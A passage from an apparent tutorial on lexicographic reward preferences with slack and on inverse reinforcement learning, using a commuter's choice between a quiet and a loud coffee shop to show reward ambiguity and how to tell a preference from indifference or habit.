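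Their objection applies to a commuter who cannot feel the difference between 10 and 10.8 minutes. Boltzmann-rational choice describes this commuter without any perceived ties. With $\beta = 1$ and no taste for quiet, they take the 10-minute route over the 10.8-minute one 69 per cent of the time, and over the 11.6-minute one 83 per cent of the time. But Dzhafarov and Perry leave aside people who see a difference and do not care about it, such as someone who knows that one sum is a cent larger and is happy with either. The threshold is still a reasonable model for these people, including a commuter who reads 10.8 on the map and does not care, and the person in Tripathi and colleagues' example of \$1,000,000 and \$1,000,001.

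### Small losses add up

A person or a robot that accepts a near-tie at every step can end up far from the best outcome. Suppose each choice gives up at most $\eta$ compared with the best choice available at that moment. The first choice costs at most $\eta$. The next costs at most $\eta$ as well, but it comes one step later and so counts $\gamma\eta$, and so on. The total loss is at most

$$\eta + \gamma\eta + \gamma^2\eta + \dots = \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

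With a slack of $\eta = 0.1$ per step, the total loss can reach 1 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 10 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Skalse and colleagues prove the bound $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ and show that it cannot be improved in general. Their example has a single state and two actions, one that gives a reward of $\eta$ at every step and one that gives no reward. Always choosing the action with no reward loses exactly $\eta/(1-\gamma)$.

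The wall in the grid gives the same result. Walking into it once and behaving optimally afterwards lowers the return by about 2.4. A slack of 2.5 allows this, and allows it again at the next step because the agent is still in the corner. An agent that walks into the wall forever gets $-1$ at every step, which adds up to $-10$. Its total loss is 24.4, ten times the loss from a single bump, even though the slack allowed every step.

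The philosopher Warren Quinn described a human version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A person wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, each slightly more painful than the last. Each week they can receive \$10,000 for turning it up one setting, but they can never turn it down. Each increase is negligible, so they keep accepting, until eventually they would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

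One can also start from the total. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, let the designer choose a total slack $\delta$ and derive the slack per step from it:

$$\eta = (1-\gamma)\,\delta.$$

If the total loss may be at most $\delta = 1$, the slack per step is 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The total loss then stays within $\delta$ even if every choice is as bad as the slack allows.

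The rule is often stricter than necessary. Suppose the total slack is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the only possible loss in a task is 1, from a single detour. The detour fits within the total, but the rule forbids it because it loses more than 0.1 in one step. At $\gamma = 1$, as in the commuter example, the formula gives a slack of zero per step however large $\delta$ is. The commuter has only one choice that matters, so we can let that choice use the whole slack. With ten such choices, a slack of 0.1 for each would keep the total loss within 1.

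### The task first, then the preference

Once we know which policies the task leaves open, we can choose the one that best satisfies the preference. This is a lexicographic problem with two rewards. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected task return of policy $\pi$, and let $J_2(\pi)$ be its expected return under a separate preference reward, which for the commuter could be 1 for the quiet shop and 0 for the loud one. We first keep the policies that do well enough on the task,

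$$\Pi_1 = \{\pi : \max_{\pi'} J_1(\pi') - J_1(\pi) \leq \delta\},$$

and then choose the policy in $\Pi_1$ with the highest $J_2$. With $\delta = 0$, the commuter's robot would take route B when $d = 0$ and route A for any longer detour. With $\delta = 1$, it would take B for detours of up to one minute.

The slack limits the harm to the task but doesn't account for how much the person values the preference. A commuter with $w = 0.1$ would not walk an extra minute for quiet, but the rule with $\delta = 1$ selects the longer route anyway, because it allows any loss within the slack for any gain in $J_2$, however small. The right slack therefore depends on the person as well as the task, which also matters when deciding whether to act on a learned reward.

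Without slack, such an order cannot always be reduced to a single number. In the pastry shop gamble, a commuter puts the task strictly first and, at $d = 0$, ranks coffee from the quiet shop above coffee from the loud shop, and both above no coffee. The commuter can swap a sure coffee from the loud shop for a 99.9 per cent chance of coffee from the quiet shop, with no coffee otherwise. They refuse because the gamble lowers the expected task return, and they would refuse at any probability below 1. If quiet coffee is worth 1 and no coffee is worth 0, loud coffee must then be worth at least 1, even though the commuter ranks it below quiet coffee.

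Expected utility theory normally rules out such people with an axiom called continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on earlier work by Hausner that drops the axiom, and identifies a condition under which preferences in an MDP need two ordered rewards instead of one.

#### Planning with a known map

Wray and colleagues assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities and all the rewards. Their algorithm, lexicographic value iteration, closely follows the listing procedure. It computes the Q-values for the most important reward and removes every action whose Q-value falls short of the best by more than the slack per step. It then repeats this for each further reward in order of importance, using only the remaining actions.

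Their model also allows the order of the rewards to depend on the state. They tested it on road maps of ten American cities, with a car that can drive itself on main roads and a driver who may become tired. When the driver is alert, the car minimises travel time, with ten seconds of slack for choosing roads where it can drive itself. When the driver is tired, avoiding manual driving comes first. In an example near Boston Common, the planned route was direct for an alert driver and longer but mostly self-driven for a tired driver.

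The usual alternative is to add the rewards together with fixed weights. Wray and colleagues construct a small problem in which no choice of weights yields the lexicographic policy, because different states require conflicting weights. Their method was not much slower than the weighted sum, taking about 16,200 seconds rather than about 14,500 on an ordinary processor for New York, the largest map. They prove that the algorithm converges when $\gamma$ is below 1, but if the order of the rewards varies between states, the proof needs an extra assumption about which group of states settles first.

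#### Learning by trial and error

Skalse and colleagues drop the assumption that the agent knows the transition probabilities. In one family of algorithms, the agent keeps a separate table of estimated Q-values for each reward. When it chooses an action, it first keeps the actions whose Q-values for the first reward are within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best. Among these, it keeps the actions within $\tau$ of the best for the second reward, then picks one of the remaining actions at random. It occasionally tries a random action from the full set so that it keeps learning about every action.

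Skalse and colleagues prove that these algorithms converge to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions. Four are standard in reinforcement learning, such as trying every action in every state infinitely often. The fifth is that the tolerance $\tau$ must be above zero but smaller than the smallest difference between the Q-values of any two actions. Taken literally, this excludes exact ties. At $d = 0$ the Q-values of the commuter's routes differ by 0, and no positive $\tau$ is smaller than that, so the theorem does not cover the case in which the second reward should decide. The proof seems to need only that $\tau$ be smaller than the smallest nonzero difference, which is probably what they meant.

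Even then, nobody knows the smallest difference in advance. Skalse and colleagues therefore prove a weaker result that holds for any tolerance. In the limit, each of the two most important rewards is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ below its value under a lexicographically optimal policy. This is enough for a task and one preference, but it guarantees nothing for a third reward, because an action that the tolerance wrongly lets through could be arbitrarily bad for that reward.

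A second family of algorithms adjusts the policy directly, improving the second reward while constraining the first to stay close to the level already reached. This makes these algorithms usable with neural networks.

The experiments prioritized safety over performance. In one, a car had to cross a busy junction, with a cost of 1 for each collision and a reward of 10 for reaching its destination. None of the algorithms, including those from other research groups, learned to avoid collisions much better than a random driver, but they did get better at reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. It also points to a risk for tied preferences, because an agent that has not learned how its actions affect the first reward may treat them as tied and choose between them using the second. For example, a robot meant to find coffee first and quiet second could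 choose the quietest building on the street because it has not yet learned which shops sell coffee.

#### Slack over the whole journey

Later work has focused on applying the slack to the whole journey instead of to each step. In *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (2022), Miura, Wray and Zilberstein note that restricting the actions state by state rules out too much, as with the single detour above, and that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. They instead measure the slack from the starting state. Their method first finds the lowest possible cost for the most important objective, then minimises the next cost subject to a limit on the first, and so on down the list.

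With slack measured this way, the best policy may have to be random. Let $d = 1$ and $\delta = 0.3$. Always taking route B loses 1, which exceeds the slack, and always taking A gives the commuter no quiet. Taking B on a random 30 per cent of mornings loses 0.3 on average, which is exactly the slack. Finding the best policy without randomness is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, write that the few earlier learning methods for lexicographic tasks were heuristics without guarantees, since the Bellman equation does not apply to them, and that some fail to reach the goal at all. The claim about the Bellman equation is too sweeping for problems without slack, where Skalse and colleagues' argument works, but the difficulty is real when the slack covers the whole journey. Suppose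 the commuter passes two forks, each with a quieter path that takes an extra minute, and the total slack is one minute. The quiet path at the second fork is acceptable only if the commuter went straight on at the first. The Bellman equation assigns a value to an action from the current state alone, and the state "at the second fork" does not include how much slack is left. A designer can make the minutes already lost part of the state, but this creates many more states. Tercan and Prabhu propose fixes for the earlier methods and a new algorithm that optimises the policy directly, which they say has the potential to address these problems.

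Wray and Zilberstein's *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences* extends the model to situations that the agent can only partly observe, and applies it to the self-driving car. Most of these methods need the designer to supply the second reward, but Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein's agent learns it. The agent puts its task first and uses the slack to avoid side effects that its model of the world left out. It learns from feedback how heavily to penalise them.

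## Working out which rewards fit the demonstrations

Most of the planning methods above need a designer to supply the second reward. An observer who has to learn it from someone's choices usually finds many candidates. The ambiguity set, which many researchers call the feasible set, contains every reward function that fits the same behaviour under a given behavioural model. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes it as the entire set of objectives that the demonstrator may be optimising.

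### The inequalities behind an optimal policy

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised this set for a person who maximises exactly. In a finite problem where the reward depends only on the state, the reward is a column $R$ of $n$ numbers, one per state. We relabel the actions so that the person's action is $a_1$ in every state. For each action $a$, let $P_a$ be the table whose entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the probability that taking $a$ in $s$ leads to $s'$.

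If the person always takes $a_1$, the value of each state is its own reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The derivation in Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the Bellman condition that $a_1$ must have the highest Q-value in every state. The reward of the current state drops out of this comparison because the person receives it whatever they do next. What remains is that $a_1$ must lead to next states that are at least as good on average, so $P_{a_1}V \geq P_a V$ for every other action $a$. Substituting for $V$ gives

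$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \geq 0 \quad \text{for every } a \neq a_1.$$

This has to hold in every row, so a problem with $n$ states and $k$ actions has $n(k-1)$ inequalities. The five-by-five grid has 75.

Only one row constrains the reward in the commuter's problem. The problem has three states: the front door, the quiet shop and the loud shop. From the door, $a_1$ leads to the quiet shop and the other action leads to the loud one. From either shop, both actions lead back to the door for the next morning. The discount factor can be any value below 1. At $d = 0$, let the reward be $10 + w$ at the quiet shop and 10 at the loud one, each covering the whole morning's walk and coffee. The row for the front door requires the quiet shop to be worth at least as much as the loud one. Since the same future follows both, this reduces to $10 + w \geq 10$, or $w \geq 0$. The rows for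 the shops reduce to $0 \geq 0$ because both actions there lead to the door.

The inequalities are linear and have zero on the right-hand side. If two rewards satisfy them, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. The ambiguity set is therefore a cone with its tip at the all-zero reward.

### The reward that fits everyone

The all-zero reward satisfies the inequalities for any policy in any environment, because it makes every policy worth 0 and so all policies tie. A reward of $c$ in every state does the same, because every policy collects $c/(1-\gamma)$. These rewards fit a commuter who goes to the quiet shop, one who goes to the loud shop and one who stands in the hall all morning, so we can't use them to predict what a commuter will do.

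Replacing $\geq$ with $>$ requires the observed action to be better than every alternative, at least in states where the alternatives lead somewhere else. This excludes the all-zero reward, but only by assuming that there are no ties. If the agent always goes north from the bottom-left corner of the grid, the strict inequality excludes the correct reward, because going east is exactly as good under that reward. If a commuter with no taste for quiet takes route B at $d = 0$, the strict inequality implies $w > 0$, a preference that the commuter doesn't have.

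The strict version excludes little else. A reward with $w = 0.000001$ satisfies it and is nearly as uninformative as $w = 0$. An algorithm therefore needs a minimum margin between the best action and the rest, but the observer cannot determine the size of that margin from the commuter's choices.

### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour alone

Several systematic changes to a reward do not change what an exact maximiser does. The simplest is positive scaling, which multiplies the whole reward by a positive constant. For example, doubling the task reward did not change the commuter's choice of route for any $d$.

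Potential shaping pays the person for reaching a state and takes the payment back when they leave. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, called its potential, and change the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Let $\Phi$ be 5 at the quiet shop and 0 everywhere else. With $\gamma = 1$, the commuter gains 5 on entering the quiet shop and loses 5 on leaving for work, so at $d = 0$ route B still returns 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, entering adds $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, and leaving one step later subtracts 5, which is discounted to the same 4.5. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are.

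An extra 0.1 for passing the signpost on route A broke the tie at $d = 0$. If the designer subtracts that 0.1 at the next step, both routes return 10, and the bonus can still help an agent learn. Shaping also limits what anyone can learn about waypoints. A learned reward may assign 5 to the quiet shop even though the commuter does not value the shop at all, because it subtracts the 5 at the door.

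Adding a constant to the reward at every step is a special case of shaping when the task never ends, but it can change behaviour when the task does end. If we add 1 to the reward for each minute of the commuter's walk, each minute has a reward of 0, and both routes have a total reward of 20 however long the detour is.

A third change moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the expected reward the same. Skalse and Abate call it S'-redistribution in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a school party fills the quiet shop on 20 per cent of mornings, and the commuter cannot know this in advance. One reward gives 3 for going there whether or not the party has come. Another gives 4 when the shop is quiet and $-1$ when it is full, so the expected reward is $0.8 \times 4 - 0.2 \times 1 = 3$. The commuter makes the same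 choice at the front door under both, although only the second reward depends on whether the shop is quiet. Redistribution can also assign any reward to events with a probability of zero.

An exact maximiser's choices also reveal very little about options worse than the best. Suppose three routes return 10, 7 and 4. If we raise the 4 to 9, the third route overtakes the second, but the person keeps taking the first. Skalse and Abate define a broad class of optimality-preserving transformations that includes all such changes. We can construct one by picking a new value for every state, then choosing rewards so that the optimal actions achieve this value exactly and all other actions fall short of it by any amount.

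### What each behavioural model leaves hidden

Skalse and Abate prove exactly which of these changes an observer can never detect, even with a complete record of the policy. The results depend on the behavioural model.

| Change to the reward | Exact maximisation | Boltzmann, $\beta$ known | Maximal causal entropy, weight known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | hidden | visible | visible |
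| Potential shaping | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| Moving reward between next states | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| Changing the values of worse options | hidden | visible | visible |

The Q-values explain the pattern. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the differences between actions stay the same, and redistribution doesn't change the Q-values. Scaling multiplies the differences. Their size doesn't affect what an exact maximiser chooses, but it does affect how often a Boltzmann-rational person takes each option. With $\beta = 1$, such a person takes the third of the three routes above on about 0.2 per cent of mornings if it returns 4, and on 26 per cent if it returns 9. But the observer can detect scaling only because they know $\beta$.

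The two noisy models therefore leave much smaller ambiguity sets. The rewards in each set rank all policies in the same order, provided the environment and discount factor don't change. Under exact maximisation, the rewards agree on which policies are best but may disagree completely about the rest. Agreement on the best policies guarantees the same full ranking for every reward only when the problem has one state and two actions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) applies the same kind of analysis to other data, including comparisons between trajectories.

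Even the claim that the rewards agree about the best policies requires an assumption about what the demonstrator does when actions tie, because several policies can exactly maximise the same reward. Skalse and Abate record only which actions an optimal demonstrator takes, not how often it takes each one. They then consider two possibilities.

If the demonstrator uses every optimal action at least some of the time, the observer learns exactly which actions are optimal in each state. A commuter who never takes route A at $d = 0$ must consider A worse, so $w > 0$, while a commuter who uses both routes has $w = 0$. The result in the table for exact maximisation assumes this kind of demonstrator.

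Alternatively, the demonstrator may sometimes use only some of the tied actions. A commuter who takes B whenever the routes tie will take B every morning whether $w = 0$ or $w = 3$, even though A is optimal only in the first case. Skalse and Abate prove that under any rule of this kind, the behaviour does not identify even the set of optimal policies. Whether the data show that the commuter certainly prefers quiet, or leave open that they have no preference, thus depends on an assumption about how people behave at ties. People who settle into a routine violate the assumption needed for the stronger conclusion.

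### Reading the reward off the action probabilities

For noisy choice, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive a formula for the whole ambiguity set. They use the maximal causal entropy model, in which the bonus for randomness at each step is $\alpha$ times the entropy of the action probabilities, a quantity that is largest when the person chooses evenly among all actions. (Cao and colleagues write $\lambda$ for $\alpha$.)

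Let $v(s)$ be the highest total the person can expect from state $s$, with all bonuses included. The value of taking action $a$ there is

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

The best policy for this person turns out to be

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - v(s)}{\alpha}\right).$$

For a single decision, this is the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1/\alpha$. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\alpha$ gives $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - v(s)$. Inserting the expression for $Q$ and solving for the reward gives

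$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

The observer knows $\alpha$, the action probabilities and the transition probabilities, but not $v$. One might hope that only the right $v$ gives a consistent answer, but every $v$ does. To see this, choose any numbers $v(s)$ and define $R$ by the last formula. In this model, the value function has to satisfy

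$$v(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a \exp\left(\frac{R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')}{\alpha}\right).$$

With our $R$, the numerator equals $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. The right-hand side becomes $v(s) + \alpha \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)$, which equals $v(s)$ because the probabilities sum to 1. Cao and colleagues show that no other function satisfies the equation when $\gamma < 1$. The invented $v$ is therefore the value function for the invented reward, and the person's best policy under that reward is the one we observed.

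They also explain the result by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ numbers. The policy gives only $n(k-1)$ independent ones, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves $n$ unknowns, one for each state. In the grid, the observer must recover 100 numbers from 75. The unknown part, $v(s)$ minus the discounted expected $v(s')$, has the form of potential shaping with $\Phi = -v$, which agrees with Skalse and Abate's result. Cao and colleagues show that a second discount factor or a sufficiently different environment can supply the missing information, apart from a constant.

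As in the Boltzmann model, a person here chooses tied actions equally often. The tie is between Q-values, so the immediate rewards need not be equal. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, action A leads to a state with $v = 10$, and action B leads to one with $v = 0$. The person chooses A and B equally often only if B's immediate reward is 9 higher than A's, which makes up for the worse future.

A person who maximises reward exactly may choose between tied actions in any proportion, so someone who always takes the same action may still value another one equally. With the noisy model, we can distinguish a tie from a strict preference only because the model includes the assumption that people choose at random between tied actions.

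Near-ties are also hard to detect when choices are noisy. With $\beta = 1$, a demonstrator choosing between two options that differ in value by 0.1 picks the better one 52.5% of the time. The observer would need about 1,600 choices for this departure from an even split to reach two standard errors.

### What the commuter reveals at $d = 0$

For a commuter who maximises reward exactly and always takes route B, the inequalities gave $w \geq 0$. Seeing the commuter take B a thousand more times would not narrow this range, which includes $w = 0$ (no preference).

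Suppose instead that the commuter is Boltzmann-rational and takes B on 80 per cent of mornings. The values of the routes differ only by $w$, so the ratio of the two probabilities is $e^{\beta w}$ and

$$\beta w = \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.386.$$

The data determine the product of $\beta$ and the value of quiet, but neither factor alone. With $\beta = 1$, quiet is worth 1.4 minutes of walking. With $\beta = 3$, it is worth 0.46 minutes to a more consistent commuter. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is worth almost 14 minutes to a commuter who chooses nearly at random.

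The known reward of $-1$ per minute would settle the scale if the commuter had to trade quiet against minutes in some choice, but at $d = 0$ the minutes are equal and cancel out. The commuter has only compared quiet with noise. Even the product $\beta w$ is uncertain in a short record. If the 80 per cent comes from 16 mornings out of 20, an approximate 95 per cent interval for $\beta w$ runs from 0.3 to 2.5.

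The result is worse for a commuter who takes B every time. Perhaps they turn left out of the front door by habit and have never thought about the music. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of choosing B on all 20 mornings is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta w}}\right)^{20}.$$

The likelihood of the demonstrations is about 0.01 when $\beta w = 1.386$, 0.38 when $\beta w = 3$, 0.87 when $\beta w = 5$ and 0.999 when $\beta w = 10$. It keeps rising towards 1 without reaching it, so it has no maximum and the maximum-likelihood estimate goes to infinity. An algorithm that fixes $\beta = 1$ and searches for the best $w$ will stop only when it runs out of steps or numerical precision. Taken literally, the result would imply that the commuter would walk any distance for quiet. Exact maximisation is a cruder model, but it gives a more sensible answer here because it implies only that $w \geq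 0$.

### How algorithms choose one reward

An algorithm usually has to output something more definite than a set of rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture from the Indian Institute of Science, explains that researchers add a secondary objective to make the answer unique, and that this objective varies between studies. The habitual commuter, who took B on all 20 mornings at $d = 0$, shows how much the answer depends on which objective is used.

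Maximum-margin methods choose rewards that make the demonstrated behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin. Ng and Russell maximise the sum of the gaps between the best and second-best actions. Scaling up the reward would widen these gaps without limit, so they cap its size. They also subtract a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute rewards, which, according to The Gradient, encourages rewards that are zero in most states. For the commuter, the gap is $w$. If the observer sets the cap to 5 and the penalty coefficient to $c$, the method maximises $w - c|w|$. It chooses $w = 5$, the strongest preference allowed, when $c$ is below 1, and $w = 0$, no preference, when $c$ is above 1.

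Ziebart and colleagues (2008) developed the method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* using noisy records of real navigation and driving. It uses a probability distribution over whole sequences of decisions. Among all distributions that match the demonstrations in the relevant respects, such as the share of mornings at the quiet shop, they use the most random one. The probability of a route is then proportional to the exponential of its return. If the commuter takes B on 80 per cent of mornings, the method returns $w = 1.386$. The previous calculation gave only the product $\beta w = 1.386$, whereas this method sets $\beta$ to 1 by convention. If the commuter takes B every morning, only an infinite $w$ matches the data.

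Cao and colleagues argue that the method also assumes a myopic demonstrator, because its formula looks like the action probabilities of someone whose future value is the same in every state. This criticism seems too strong for short tasks with a fixed start and certain outcomes, where the future values cancel along each route, so a person who plans ahead produces the same probabilities for whole routes as the formula. The criticism is more convincing for long, discounted tasks with uncertain outcomes.

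In Bayesian IRL, Ramachandran and Amir combine the observed actions with prior knowledge to get a probability distribution over rewards. The distribution can represent uncertainty, which is useful when many rewards fit. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the observer's prior for $w$ is a bell curve centred on zero. After 20 mornings at B, the most probable value of $w$ is 2.1 if the prior's standard deviation is 1 minute, and 5.8 if it is 10 minutes. The prior keeps the estimate finite, but the estimate depends on the prior's width.

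More mornings would make these two observers revise their estimates upwards, but when $\beta$ is unknown, some disagreements remain however many mornings they observe at $d = 0$. Suppose an observer's prior makes the pair $\beta = 1$, $w = 1.39$ three times as probable as the pair $\beta = 0.1$, $w = 13.9$. Both pairs predict the same 80–20 split, so the observer still favours the first pair three to one after a thousand mornings.

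Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose choosing the centre of the feasible set. They want to carry behaviour over to new environments, where different rewards from the set may lead to different policies. The centre is a reasonable compromise, but an unbounded cone has no centre, so we have to bound the set first, and the centre depends on the bounds we choose. If $w$ lies between 0 and 5, the centre is 2.5, and raising the upper bound to 10 moves it to 5.

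| Method | Added assumption | Chosen value of $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | cap of 5, penalty coefficient below 1 | 5 |
| Maximum margin | cap of 5, penalty coefficient above 1 | 0 |
| Centre of the set | cap of 5 | 2.5 |
| Maximum entropy | $\beta = 1$ | no finite value |
| Bayesian, most probable value | $\beta = 1$, prior deviation of 1 minute | 2.1 |
| Bayesian, most probable value | $\beta = 1$, prior deviation of 10 minutes | 5.8 |

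All six rows use the same 20 mornings, which are compatible with every $w$ from 0 upwards under exact maximisation. The differences between the rows therefore come entirely from the assumptions in the middle column. A paper or product that reports a single learned reward without its cap, penalty or prior omits the assumption that determined the value.

Some uses do not require knowing $w$. Abbeel and Ng showed that a machine can perform almost as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, without recovering that reward. A robot that takes route B on 80 per cent of mornings, as the commuter does, gives the commuter an average reward of $0.8w$ from quiet, the same as the commuter gets without the robot, whatever $w$ is.

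### When demonstrators are not optimal

The inequalities so far assume that the person never makes a mistake. *Reward Compatibility* also defines the feasible set without this assumption and without choosing a formula for the mistakes. It assumes only that the expert's policy falls short of the best by an amount in a known range, from $L$ to $U$. If the commuter takes B at $d = 0$ and may lose up to 1 minute's worth of reward, the condition weakens from $w \geq 0$ to $w \geq -1$, so the commuter may slightly prefer the loud shop. If the observer knows that the commuter is losing between 1 and 2 minutes' worth, $w$ must lie between $-2$ and $-1$, and the visits to the quiet shop become evidence that the commuter prefers noise.

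In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) combine demonstrations from several imperfect people. For each person, they find all the rewards under which the return lost is at most a bound $\epsilon$ given for that person, then keep only the rewards that fit everyone. Suppose that at $d = 0$ one commuter takes B and another takes A, and each may lose up to 1. The first choice implies $w \geq -1$ and the second implies $w \leq 1$, so $w$ must lie between $-1$ and 1.

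Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set strictly shrinks if the new demonstrator does enough new things and does them well enough. Let $m$ be the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and let $u$ be the share of the new demonstrator's discounted visits that fall outside those pairs. The set shrinks if the new demonstrator's bound is below $u/m$. With $m = 50$ and $u = 0.2$, the bound has to be below 0.004. This is less demanding than it looks, because Kim and colleagues scale the rewards to sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, which makes typical rewards very small.

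Kim and colleagues also show that no demonstrator has to be nearly optimal if the group together covers enough of the environment. In their main test, a $20 \times 20$ grid had 20 portals that offered shortcuts, and each demonstrator knew only one. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with a maximum-entropy method.

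A second test used a small language model and five demonstrators who could each use one arithmetic tool correctly. The learned model rated the correct response above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for maximum entropy. In both tests, the demonstrators made systematic errors, such as ignoring every portal they did not know. Maximum entropy assumes that errors are random and become rarer as they lose more reward, so these conditions were difficult for it.

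Even after allowing for mistakes, a constant reward still fits every demonstrator. Kim and colleagues warn that a solver may return this trivial reward depending on its objective or tie-breaking rule. The choice between tied rewards can therefore be arbitrary. To avoid this, they select a reward that separates the demonstrators as far as possible from a policy known to be much worse. This is another secondary objective, but it uses some outside information, as do the error bounds. When nobody knows the bounds, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results.

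The method also assumes that all the demonstrators share one reward. That is plausible for portals and arithmetic, where everyone is attempting the same task, but much less so for tastes. Suppose one commuter loves quiet, with $w = 3$, and another loves bustle, with $w = -3$. At $d = 0$ the first takes B and the second takes A, and neither makes a mistake, so both have a bound of zero. The first choice gives $w \geq 0$ and the second gives $w \leq 0$. Only $w = 0$ fits both, so the method returns a reward under which neither commuter has a preference.

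## Telling a preference from indifference, habit or error

We cannot conclude from a learned $w = 0$ that a commuter is indifferent to noise, or from $w = 3$ that they like quiet. If someone takes route B on twenty mornings at $d = 0$, at least five explanations fit, and they predict different behaviour when conditions change.

| Explanation | Further behaviour that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Strict preference for quiet | Still takes B when B becomes slightly worse, and moves to A if the two shops swap places |
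| Indifference, settled by habit or chance | Takes A for any small advantage that they notice and think about |
| Inability to compare the shops | Small advantages on either side do not settle the choice, and they may pay to put it off |
| Mistake, such as turning the wrong way half asleep | Takes A when they have more time or a reminder |
| False belief, such as thinking that A is longer | Stops favouring B after seeing the correct map |

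A person without a favourite may be indifferent between the options or unable to compare them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, someone is indifferent if each option is at least as good to them as the other, and their preferences are incomplete if neither is. A reward function cannot represent incomplete preferences because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. An IRL algorithm applied to a commuter who cannot compare their options will therefore infer either a preference or a tie.

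The entry also separates incomplete preferences by whether the person could complete them. Some people have not thought about the question but would reach one answer on reflection. Others could settle it in several ways, and nothing determines which. In the hardest cases nothing would settle it, as when someone has to compare the death of a friend with the deaths of two acquaintances. Only the first group has a ranking for an observer to discover.

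### Making the chosen option slightly worse

The simplest test is to make the chosen option slightly worse, or add a small bonus to the other one, and see whether the choice persists. Economists usually credit this test to the statistician Leonard Savage.

Suppose roadworks add six seconds to route B, giving A a relative bonus of $d = 0.1$. For a commuter with $w = 0$, B is now worth 9.9 and A is worth 10, so an exact maximiser moves to A. For one with $w = 3$, B is still worth 12.9. Staying on B implies $w \geq 0.1$. Moving to A implies only $w \leq 0.1$, which includes some very weak preferences for quiet, so the bonus should be as small as possible. But commuters who don't notice six seconds, or who turn left out of habit, will also stay on B, so the bonus must still be large enough to get their attention.

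An undecided commuter may also keep taking route B, because a six-second difference won't settle whether they prefer quiet or bustle. To distinguish them from someone who prefers quiet, the observer can close route B for a month, so that A becomes the usual route, then reopen B and make A six seconds longer. Someone who prefers quiet will return to B, whereas an undecided person may stay with A. Someone acting out of habit may stay with A too, so the observer should also break the routine, for instance by asking the commuter to pick a route from a card each morning.

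The test also loses most of its power when choices are noisy. At $\beta = 1$ and $d = 0.1$, a Boltzmann-rational commuter with $w = 0$ takes B on 47.5 per cent of mornings, and one with $w = 3$ takes it on about 95 per cent. The commuter who likes quiet is therefore twice as likely to take B on a given morning. At $d = 0$ the ratio is already 1.9, so the bonus adds almost nothing.

### Comparing choices across menus

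Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that an observer can distinguish the two conditions from choices alone by looking at several menus. Add a third route to the commuter's problem, $A'$, which goes to the loud shop but takes 11 minutes. At $d = 0$ the commuter behaves as follows:

- Given A and $A'$, they always take A.
- Given A and B, they sometimes take A and sometimes B.
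- Given B and $A'$, they sometimes take B and sometimes $A'$.

If A and B were equally good, B would be better than $A'$, just as A is, and the commuter would never choose $A'$ over B. The commuter does choose $A'$ over B, so A and B are not tied. The commuter cannot compare the quiet shop with the loud one, and a minute's difference is too small to change that.

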